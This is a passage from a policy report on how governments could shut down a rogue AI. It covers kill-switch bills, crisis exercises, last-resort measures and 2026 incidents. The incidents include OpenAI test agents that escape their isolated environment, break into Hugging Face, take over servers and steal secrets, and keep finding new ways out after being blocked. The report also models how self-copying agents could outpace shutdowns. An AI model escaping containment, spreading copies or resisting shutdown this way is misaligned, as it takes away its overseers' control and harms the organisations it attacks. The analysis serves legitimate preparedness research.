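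Several days is too long for an emergency shutdown, because an agent like the one in the Brown scenario could use that time to copy itself or attack more organizations. Officials who can enter the building can switch off the generators or unplug the right machines, so cutting the grid connection adds little. If they cannot get in, cutting it may still do little, because the generators would run until their tanks were empty even if officials stopped fuel trucks from reaching the site.

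A growing number of sites may not use the grid as their main power supply. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that the risk-analysis firm Occam Edge tracks 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on their own generation, with an announced capacity of about 10.6 gigawatts. That would power about eight million H100s, at roughly 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its supporting equipment. Many of these projects may be late or never open. For example, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a planned 2.5-gigawatt project. A government could cut off the gas supply to such a site, but diesel generators might take over, as they did at a small off-grid data center in Virginia when its gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July 2026.

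Cutting power abruptly could also harm people who have nothing to do with the AI system. ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes an incident near Washington in which data centers using 3.1 gigawatts disconnected from the grid within about 30 seconds after a power line went down. Lights flickered as far away as Chicago. Electricity supply and demand have to stay in balance, so suddenly losing a very large customer disturbs the grid even though it frees up electricity. A utility could safely disconnect one small building, but to disconnect several of the largest sites, it would want to reduce their load in steps and would need the operators' cooperation or more time.

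### The American bills

No U.S. federal law gives officials a shutdown power designed for AI. Companies have made voluntary promises, including at the Seoul summit in 2024, but these do not authorize a government to give orders. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a House bill that Ted Lieu (D-California) introduced on July 23 with Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas).

The bill would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices. It would cover companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security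 within 15 days.

The department could issue an emergency order once it had determined, in consultation with the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence, that an incident had occurred. The bill covers four kinds of incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
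- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Under the last two, officials could act before anyone was hurt. The order would have to be proportionate. When writing the rules, the department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system or moving its users to an earlier version. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would check compliance by inspection or other means.

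A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to comply in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. This process suits an emergency because the shutdown would happen before the dispute was resolved. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered. A developer with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, might be able to afford the fine, but the government could also sue it.

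Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. That criticism is only partly fair to the Lieu bill, which would require companies to have working controls and officials to verify their use. But the bill does not give the department a general power over utilities, internet companies or data-center owners, so it would do little once an AI had escaped its provider's controls.

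It would probably not solve the Brown scenario either. The mid-sized company that adapted the model would be unlikely to earn $500 million from it. The developer might be large enough to be covered, but its license gave it no control over the agent. The department could change the definition of a covered company, or its rules could require developers to keep a way of stopping licensed copies. That requirement would give developers a connection into their customers' private systems, which the customers might not want and hackers could try to use.

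The bill also may not cover the Hugging Face attack. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but a covered incident has to occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," and the agents were taking part in an internal test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer could argue that the test legally ended when the agents entered another company's computers, and the bill supports that reading by defining red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. That definition does not settle whether the bill covers an unreleased model. Congress could remove both doubts by covering any system that leaves its test environment.

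An order under the bill could affect other countries, because it would bind the company and the text does not limit a shutdown to machines in the United States. If the company could stop its servers in Malaysia remotely, the United States would not need Malaysia's help, but Malaysian hospitals or banks might lose a service without warning. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) mentions that American export controls temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models in June 2026. The bill requires companies to notify users, but it does not require the department to consult other governments.

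### Prospects in Congress and California

In late November 2026 the Lieu bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on January 3, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it in the next session, when he will chair the House Democratic caucus and his party will control both chambers.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that no AI safety bill in the Senate had a timetable for a vote, and that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to introduce a similar bill there on September 16. That same day, the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act, apparently the same bill. ITPro reports that Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill of that name on September 24.

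Support from both parties has not yet produced agreement on a text. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers had no clear consensus on which ideas to include in a final law. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should replace state rules. According to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026), President Trump favors "self-policing" by the industry and said before the midterm elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

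California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 18, 2026, set up a panel of experts to recommend safety measures, including emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks that the shutoffs work. The order does not itself create a shutdown power. Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers build kill switches, according to The Indian Express. If California later required shutoffs, the rule could apply to many leading developers because they have their headquarters there. State officials would still need the companies' remote controls to stop machines in Texas or abroad.

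### Powers in the European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives Europe a clearer legal basis for removing a dangerous product than the United States has. But the power comes from product-safety law, where officials usually evaluate a product and hear from its maker before they act. Withdrawal would end the model's supply to Europeans but would not necessarily stop every machine in Europe that runs it. If criminals had stolen a copy, or a copy was running itself, there would be no cooperative provider to receive the request.

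China's government has broader powers over services and networks. Its 2023 rules on generative AI allow regulators to order a provider to suspend its service, and to arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules. The Cybersecurity Law allows temporary restrictions on communications in a particular area during a major security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. The state also owns the main electricity-grid and telecommunications companies, so officials would have fewer private owners to persuade than American officials would.

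China therefore looks better able to issue an order quickly, although legal texts cannot show how quickly its officials would find the right machines. Backup generators work the same way in both countries. If China blocked a foreign service, that service would still run abroad, as with country D's order in the five-country example.

### The British refusal

Britain's government has refused to take a special shutdown power. In September 2026, members of Parliament were pressing for a law that would let ministers order a shutdown in an emergency. The Cabinet Office told the BBC that it "cannot simply turn AI off," according to TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The Cabinet Office argued that blocking access to a model or closing infrastructure would not stop someone from developing and hosting the same model elsewhere. It also suggested that developers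 were responsible for building in safeguards.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related objection to national kill switches. He said a country that switched off access to a model would gain little protection, because superintelligent systems built in the United States would still overwhelm it. He saw more promise in companies working together.

Supporters of a shutdown power focus on what British officials could do in an emergency. Lord Clement-Jones warned that the security services and regulators have "no specific agile statutory mechanism to compel a physical or digital shutdown," TechRadar reports. Supporters think a power that helps with some incidents is worth having even if it cannot stop every copy of a system. Helen Toner, who directs CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, takes a similar position in NDTV's *Former OpenAI Board Member Warns No 'Kill Switch' Will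 Help*. She expects emergency shutdowns at several levels to deal with some problems, but notes that AI can run on computers outside American jurisdiction.

The Cabinet Office and Kokotajlo are right about a model that already exists abroad. A British order cannot remove it, and Britain has too little of the world's computing power for a domestic shutdown to slow a race between the United States and China. Their argument is weaker when the danger comes from a particular system running in Britain. If an agent in a data center near London is attacking hospitals, turning off its machines can end the attack, because a model's weights do no damage unless a computer is running them. Someone in another country could still run the same model.

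The British argument also leads to a bad result if every government accepts it. Suppose copies of a rogue AI are spread equally across five countries. Each government could stop only 20% of the copies, so each could reason that a shutdown power was pointless. If all five declined to create one, they would be unable to carry out a joint shutdown that could have stopped every copy. Copies elsewhere are therefore a reason for Britain to create a power at home and seek agreements with other host states.

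Action by companies, which Kokotajlo prefers, has a practical advantage because a developer can stop its own copies in many countries at once. Such action would not help with the licensed agent in the Brown scenario or with stolen weights. In those cases, foreign governments would depend on British officials to deal with any machines in Britain.

Even an unused shutdown power would burden businesses, which would have to prepare for the sudden loss of a model. A minister might also use the power too readily or for political reasons. Requirements like those in the Lieu bill, for a proportionate response and a fast appeal, would reduce these risks. The British government's stated objection was about effectiveness, though, and it doesn't show that the power would do more harm than good.

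Britain could still join an international suspension without such a law already in place, because Parliament would probably have weeks to pass one. Ministers would find it harder to promise that they could switch off a rogue system on the day another government asked.

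## Crisis exercises and a study of last-resort measures: what happens if a rogue AI has already spread

A capable rogue AI could copy itself to machines in dozens of countries while officials were still looking for the legal power to switch it off. No known incident has gone that far, although AI agents broke into outside computers in 2026. Researchers have studied this scenario through exercises, in which officials and analysts act out an invented crisis, and through desk research on which emergency measures might still work.

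### The Robot Insurgency exercise

In October 2025, Predd and colleagues published the results of Robot Insurgency, a two-hour exercise that RAND had run four times since the spring with different players. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a security crisis. A facilitator played the national security advisor, an expert briefed the group, and fictional staff offered courses of action to discuss.

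In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks have occurred around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. The government has confirmed that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows what their goals are.

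Seventeen of the 50 players were current or former US officials, either principals (senior decision-makers) or staff. The rest were analysts from RAND and other research organizations. The mix varied a great deal from one run to the next:

| Run | Principals | Government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
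| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Eleven of the 17 officials were in the fourth run, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. A view that came up in all four runs was therefore shared by both experienced officials and people who had never worked in government.

### Confronting China or working with it

The players' preferred response depended on who they thought had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would have to work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

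They saw no way to prepare for all of these at once. Predd and colleagues explain that it would be very difficult to mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for deep cooperation against an AI.

A wrong guess could be costly either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials have to choose before they know the culprit, and that their choice leads to one of these losses:

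| Response | Loss if China attacked | Loss if a rogue AI attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 20 | 100 |
| Work with China | 60 | 20 |

If both explanations seem equally likely, confronting China leads to an average loss of 60 points, compared with 40 for working with it. Officials should confront China only if they are more than two-thirds sure that it attacked. If they knew who was responsible, they could keep the loss to 20 in either case, so at even odds a reliable answer would reduce the average loss by up to 20 points. But if each day of delay adds 10 points, waiting more than two days for an answer would do more harm than good, and the players got theirs after a week.

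Players in every run wanted the government to invest in faster attribution, meaning the ability to work out who or what is behind an attack. They wanted to know who had built or owned the agents, and whether the attack was deliberate or an accident.

Even if American officials were certain that a rogue AI was responsible, China would have to reach the same conclusion. If the agents came from an American company or attacked through American servers, Chinese officials might suspect the US government. A US denial would not help much, since a guilty government would also blame a rogue AI. Robot Insurgency did not test this, because the players learned at the start of the second turn who was responsible, and nobody played China.

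*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an exercise with a similar ambiguity. The exercise began with unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory, and signs of foreign interference appeared later. An official who had already called Beijing for help by then would have to decide whether to keep talking.

### Steps that fit any culprit

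The Robot Insurgency players also looked for "no-regret" steps, which would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, and preparing to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Isolating data centers is the most useful of these measures for a joint shutdown. The United States could start with its own data centers without deciding whether China was an enemy or a partner, and it could ask other governments to do the same. Isolation would be less provocative than preparations to protect military command systems, which Chinese generals could mistake for preparations for war. But officials would have to know which data centers to isolate, and they may lack the legal power to force owners to comply.

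The players found they had no plan for carrying out a shutdown. In every run, they questioned whether the United States could shut down vehicles, robots and industrial controls on a large scale. They wanted to stop only the riskiest machines, but didn't know which ones those were. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical infrastructure sectors as a list of what to protect, but those sectors are far too broad to identify which machines to shut down.

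They also recognized that the government would need help from the companies that make and operate the machines. Many of the robots might be imports, so some of those companies would be abroad. Some players wanted physical shutdown switches, because an AI that had taken over a machine could ignore a command sent through the machine's software. In the two runs where players discussed how to introduce such switches, they worried about security and civil rights.

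In every run, some players wanted to continue developing AI for cyberdefense during the crisis, because they expected to need AI to defend against AI-enabled attacks. Players also wanted to capture copies of the rogue model and study them, probably with help from AI companies, which employ most of the experts. Both aims conflict with switching off every AI data center. A government would have to decide beforehand which facilities to keep running for its defenders, and would need a way to check that the rogue AI had not reached those facilities.

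### European and Chinese participants

*"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND has run hundreds of simulations of AI crises, some for international partners. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three such simulations, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members dealing with criminals who used a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks.

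The officials' government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. To act against the company, they would have to admit a failure of oversight and damage a strategic national asset. They also could not independently judge how dangerous the model was, and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. A foreign government asking for a shutdown could expect the same reluctance, from officials who might know little more about the model than the foreign government did.

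In the second turn, another developer's model appeared with the same abilities and few safety constraints. It was open-weight, meaning anyone could download its weights. The officials lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer, much as country A in the five-country example has no control over the copy in country E.

Shamir and colleagues report that the officials needed international cooperation but found negotiations too slow during the crisis. They had no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes a national emergency, and spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They also discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. Sharing only with allies would leave out China, whose help they needed with a rogue AI that had spread there.

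CIGI, a Canadian policy institute, also held a full-day exercise with the government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that exercise, urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately, because they are becoming more plausible and could arrive soon.

Chinese and European experts discussed AI crises at four unofficial ("Track II") meetings in 2024 and 2025. *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, summarizes the meetings. In one scenario, a military AI system mistakes a civilian ship for something else. Another involved AI-enabled weapons in a war zone. Neither scenario involved an AI that had escaped human control.

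In the ship scenario, participants found that agencies and countries had no standard way to communicate about an incident, which could make it escalate. The same problem would arise with a rogue AI. The participants recommended exchanging information about technical faults and major risks, and slowing down AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgment. Slowing down would be harder if a rogue AI kept spreading while people deliberated.

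Other exercises have used Americans to play the Chinese side. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* is a journalist's account of a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, in which political staffers and China specialists in Washington played senior Chinese officers. Their choices are an American estimate of what Chinese leaders would do, although the specialists may know a good deal about Chinese policy.

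### How far to trust the players

Girven, who works on the RAND exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness." The exercises are good at exposing dilemmas and missing plans. The players had to recommend something within two hours, so they noticed that calling China depended on first attributing the attack. A researcher listing both as sensible steps might miss this. If 11 current and former officials don't know of a workable shutdown plan, the people who would have to carry one out probably don't either.

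The exercises are much weaker evidence of what leaders would do. A player who recommends cooperating with China doesn't have to persuade a president, face voters or explain the decision to families in Los Angeles. The players' view that Chinese help would be vital is an informed opinion about what the United States would need, but it doesn't show whether China would help. RAND also invited people partly for their interest in AI policy, so they may have taken the threat more seriously than a typical cabinet would.

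The design also influenced the results. The research team chose a loss of control as the scenario, supplied the courses of action and decided afterwards which parts of the discussion mattered most. Running more sessions would not remove this influence. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise (2026), about an AI-designed virus, had ten runs and 119 participants. This makes its list of common concerns more reliable, but the participants were still reacting to a scenario RAND had written.

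Changing what the players know would be more informative. Predd and colleagues plan runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly. If players who know that a rogue AI is responsible still hesitate to work with China, mistrust must be a bigger obstacle than uncertainty about who attacked.

### Three measures the United States might take alone

Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread as far as they had in the second turn. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Michael Vermeer, who helped write the report on the exercise, told Vox that people often "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities."

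*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three last-resort measures. Vermeer chose measures that could have a worldwide effect and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice. He assumed an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe.

| Measure | Effect on the rogue AI | Damage to society | Other dangers |
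|---|---|---|---|
| High-altitude electromagnetic pulse | Highly uncertain | Massive damage to power supplies and other essential services | Nuclear retaliation |
| Global internet shutdown | Might slow its spread, but is unlikely to be complete | Severe disruption of essential services and the economy | People lose the network they need to organize a response |
| Specialized counter-AI | Speculative, though more promising than the other two | Probably less than from the other two | The new AI could itself escape control |

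An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics over a wide area. Some of the AI's hardware might survive, because shielding varies greatly across buildings and equipment. The AI could then recover while people had no electricity, leaving them worse off than before. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war. To avoid that, the United States would have to explain its intentions and be believed, so even this "unilateral" measure would depend on communicating with rivals. Vermeer considers the measure highly unattractive in all but the most extreme circumstances.

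The internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Many of the organizations that run it are outside the United States, so the US government probably couldn't shut it down without their help. A partial shutdown might still make it harder for a rogue AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies, but existing copies would keep running. Somebody would have to find and remove them while hospitals, banks and government offices were also cut off.

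The third measure would use one AI against another. One version would spread to the same computers as the rogue AI and take computing power away from it. Another would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other measures, but nobody has shown that they would. A counter-AI with strict limits on its behavior may be too weak to defeat a rogue AI that has none, but if its makers remove those limits, it may become a second rogue AI.

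The defenders would have one advantage, since they could give their counter-AI whole data centers while the rogue AI had to steal computing power. A general shutdown would remove that advantage. The counter-AI would also have to enter computers in other countries, and governments that had not agreed to this could mistake it for an American cyberattack.

Vermeer suggests that a combination of measures might work better than any single one, but warns that even a combination might fail. He concludes that existing tools may not stop an AI that has spread worldwide, so preventing such a crisis is essential. He also concludes that governments should coordinate their plans before a crisis begins. Each government could then act locally and quickly, which would do less damage than a worldwide measure by one country.

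His study supports the first conclusion better than the last. He shows that the United States has poor options if it acts alone in an extreme case, but he did not test whether a coordinated shutdown would succeed in the same case. A widely distributed AI would make a coordinated shutdown difficult too. He calls the study preliminary, and he deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to data centers, and anything that required lengthy coordination.

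### Acting at the same time

A joint shutdown would have to remove copies of the AI faster than it makes new ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies of a rogue AI are spread equally over five countries and that their number doubles every 12 hours. If four countries remove all their copies and the fifth does nothing, 200 copies remain and can grow back to 1,000 in about 28 hours. If all five act together and remove 99% of the copies, the remaining ten need about 80 hours to grow back to 1,000. If the countries act one after another, a day apart, the copies still running quadruple between one country's shutdown and the next.

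Even the best of these results only gives officials time to act. During those 80 hours, they would have to cut the network links the AI was using, repair the security flaws that had let it in and hunt for the last copies. That is probably why the Robot Insurgency players emphasized locking down networks with China. If governments switched off machines and later reconnected them unchanged, the AI could return.

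The European exercises suggest that governments could not negotiate a response like this during the crisis. The Robot Insurgency players reached a similar view. In every run, they wanted plans for rapid international cooperation and a private back channel to Chinese officials, set up beforehand so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat.

Chatham House (2026), a British policy institute, is more hopeful about what a crisis could do for diplomacy. It argues that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious for governments and companies to ignore, and that a crisis such as a loss of control could create a narrow opportunity for agreement. This is plausible for a limited incident that frightens governments and leaves them months to respond. It would not help with an AI that doubled its copies every 12 hours,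 because governments would need the agreement in place before the crisis made one possible.

Technical experts may be able to do some of the preparation even when relations between their governments are bad. Chatham House points to the response to WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, when direct contacts between experts worked outside ordinary diplomacy. Unofficial talks on rogue AI have also begun. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), three American policy specialists, describe in *Ahead of Beijing* how they discussed loss of control with Chinese counterparts on a trip to China about two weeks before the May 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. They could not commit their government to anything, but such talks could help officials agree on what evidence would convince both sides that an attack came from a rogue AI.

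Officials would also need a way to reach each other that the AI could not disrupt or imitate. In one Robot Insurgency run, players pointed out that agents spreading on this scale would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A Chinese official who received an urgent call for help, apparently from an American, would then have to work out whether the AI had faked it.

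## Cases from 2026: a US order that cut off models worldwide, and AI agents that crossed borders

In 2026, three events tested parts of what the exercises had only simulated. In June, the United States cut off two AI models worldwide with one order to their developer. Six days later, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

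### The order of June 12

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 in the second week of June. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are versions of the same model. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while only selected customers could use Mythos 5.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to both models by "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States," according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company announced the same day that it was disabling both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

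The legal basis was the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department uses to control exports of sensitive goods and technology. Dasgupta (2026) reports in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* that the department notified Anthropic both models would be subject to these rules. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States can also count as an export under the rules, known as a "deemed export." National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

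The order came ten days after President Trump set up a scheme for the government to vet advanced models before release. Developers could choose whether to take part, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*. Colgan and colleagues found that American officials have no fast, lawful way to cut a rogue AI's power. But the June order shows that officials can sometimes get the same result from the developer within hours by using a law written for another purpose.

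### Why every customer lost access

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic would have had to separate Americans from everyone else among the hundreds of millions of people it says have access to the model.

Anthropic disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying. Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough, because many businesses connect their own software directly to Anthropic's models, and their employees may use a model without logging in to it. National Law Review warns that a company could break the rules if a foreign employee or contractor used such a tool, or if the company's systems automatically passed that person's requests to the model.

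The domestic shutdown was therefore a side effect, and officials could not count on it happening again. If developers learn to screen users by nationality, a similar order would leave the model running for Americans. An order restricting who may use a model is also poorly suited to a model that acts by itself. If OpenAI had received an order with the same wording in July, it would have had to lock its foreign employees out of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, but not to stop the agents.

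### How the order ended

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return on July 1 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Fable 5 had been unavailable for about 18 days.

The department never publicly explained its concern, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak," a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.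 The company said other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new releases.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the danger look small, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. Without a public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented any harm. They also can't tell whether Anthropic fixed something during those 18 days or officials changed their minds.

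Anthropic had to obey the order whether or not it was convinced, so this secrecy did not weaken the order. But if the United States asked Malaysia to shut down a popular service and gave no details, Malaysian officials would have little reason to agree. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. The shutdown bills introduced in Congress later that summer would partly provide one.

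### Reactions abroad

As Anthropic described it, the directive made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Read literally, the directive barred the institute's British staff from using the model.

The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* described the order as a change in the purpose of export controls, which had typically restricted physical goods such as chips and now determined who could use a piece of software. It questioned how far anyone could rely on AI that a government order could cut off. This mattered to India because Anthropic had been discussing whether to give a handful of Indian organizations access to Mythos Preview, an earlier model that could find serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic has also announced that Tata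 Consultancy Services, an Indian company, will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. Although the June order did not affect most Claude models, a later order might.

Some businesses may not have known they depended on Fable 5. Software can be set to switch automatically to a developer's newest model, so a company's tools could have started using Fable 5 that week without anyone choosing it. National Law Review advised companies to search their systems for such connections.

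A foreign government or company can protect itself against a cutoff by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face did this in July for a different reason. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried to analyze the attack on its systems with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because these contained real attack code. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, on its own computers, where no order to Anthropic or OpenAI could have switched it off. Hugging Face advised other organizations to have such a model ready before an attack.

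The US order gave other countries a reason to protect themselves by replacing hosted American models with local copies, which makes future shutdowns harder. Each country that does so is then in the position of country E in the five-country example, because an order to the developer would not stop its copy.

### What the order did not test

The June order did not need help or consent from any foreign government, including those of the countries whose data centers ran the models, and nobody had to enter a building or unplug a machine. The order is good evidence that one state can stop a hosted model abroad through its developer, as country A could in the example.

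The conditions for a shutdown were also about as favorable as they could be. Anthropic disagreed with the directive but obeyed it at once. The company had much to lose by defying the government. The Indian Express reports that it was preparing to go public after being valued at $965 billion. Anthropic understood the concern to be that people would misuse the model, so this was not a case of a model resisting shutdown.

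A rival country would not have accepted the order as a suspension of AI development either, because it did not require Anthropic to delete the weights or turn off any chips, and American employees could lawfully have continued to use and improve both models. Chinese officials could have confirmed that the public service had stopped, but would have learned nothing about work inside the company. The quick return of access also shows that other governments would have little time to react if a country abandoned a halt of this kind.

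### The Hugging Face attack

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking tests of their hacking skills in an environment that OpenAI meant to be isolated. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how they got out on July 8 and searched outside computers for answers to the tests. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. It removed the attackers and replaced stolen credentials. On July 16, it announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. It also reported the attack to law enforcement.

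OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alert flagged strange activity inside OpenAI's network. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service, and they contacted Hugging Face on July 20. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible, and announced this on July 21.

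It therefore took about a week after the attack to identify the attacker, as long as in the Robot Insurgency exercise. Open Forum's *Running amok* reports that Hugging Face at first suspected a deliberate attack by a leading AI company, presumably a Chinese one. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, mentions a "frontier lab" but not China in the public remark it quotes, so the Chinese part may be Open Forum's own reading. Still, Hugging Face could not have ruled China out that week. If the agents had broken into a military network instead, American officials might have had to decide how to treat China before they knew that the attacker was American.

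### Who could have stopped the agents

Hugging Face could remove the agents only from its own computers, because the models ran on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI had several chances to stop them before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to one of the hacking tests, but those on call advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal server and put it out of action. OpenAI found that the agents had taken control of the server. It then rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7. The agents found another way out the next day.

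Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The company was technically able to stop the tests in June, but its staff did not think the situation was serious enough to do so. A law that only required developers to have an off switch would not have changed that decision.

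Even after OpenAI decided to act, shutting down the models took time. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. By July 23, staff reported that all work using the family of models behind the attack had shut down. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model and other models derived from it. On July 29, it shut down one more version from the same family that it had not identified earlier.

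OpenAI had full authority over its own machines, but it took ten days from the first alert to shut down the last version it found. This may be partly because the version was little used and OpenAI saw little danger in it. Even so, officials who had to find copies at several companies in several countries would probably need longer, unless those companies already kept complete lists of what they were running.

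The incident also shows why stopping one model may not be enough. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind. They used these to regain control of the internal server. A government that ordered a shutdown would also have to make sure that somebody cleaned up the affected systems before other AI agents used them.

In its account of its initial response, OpenAI names the security company CrowdStrike and two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, but no government. The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, responded on July 24 by advising organizations that use AI agents to take steps such as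 limiting the agents' permissions and having a way to halt them. Hugging Face and OpenAI are both based in the United States and could contain the attack without asking a foreign government for help.

### The Medicare portal

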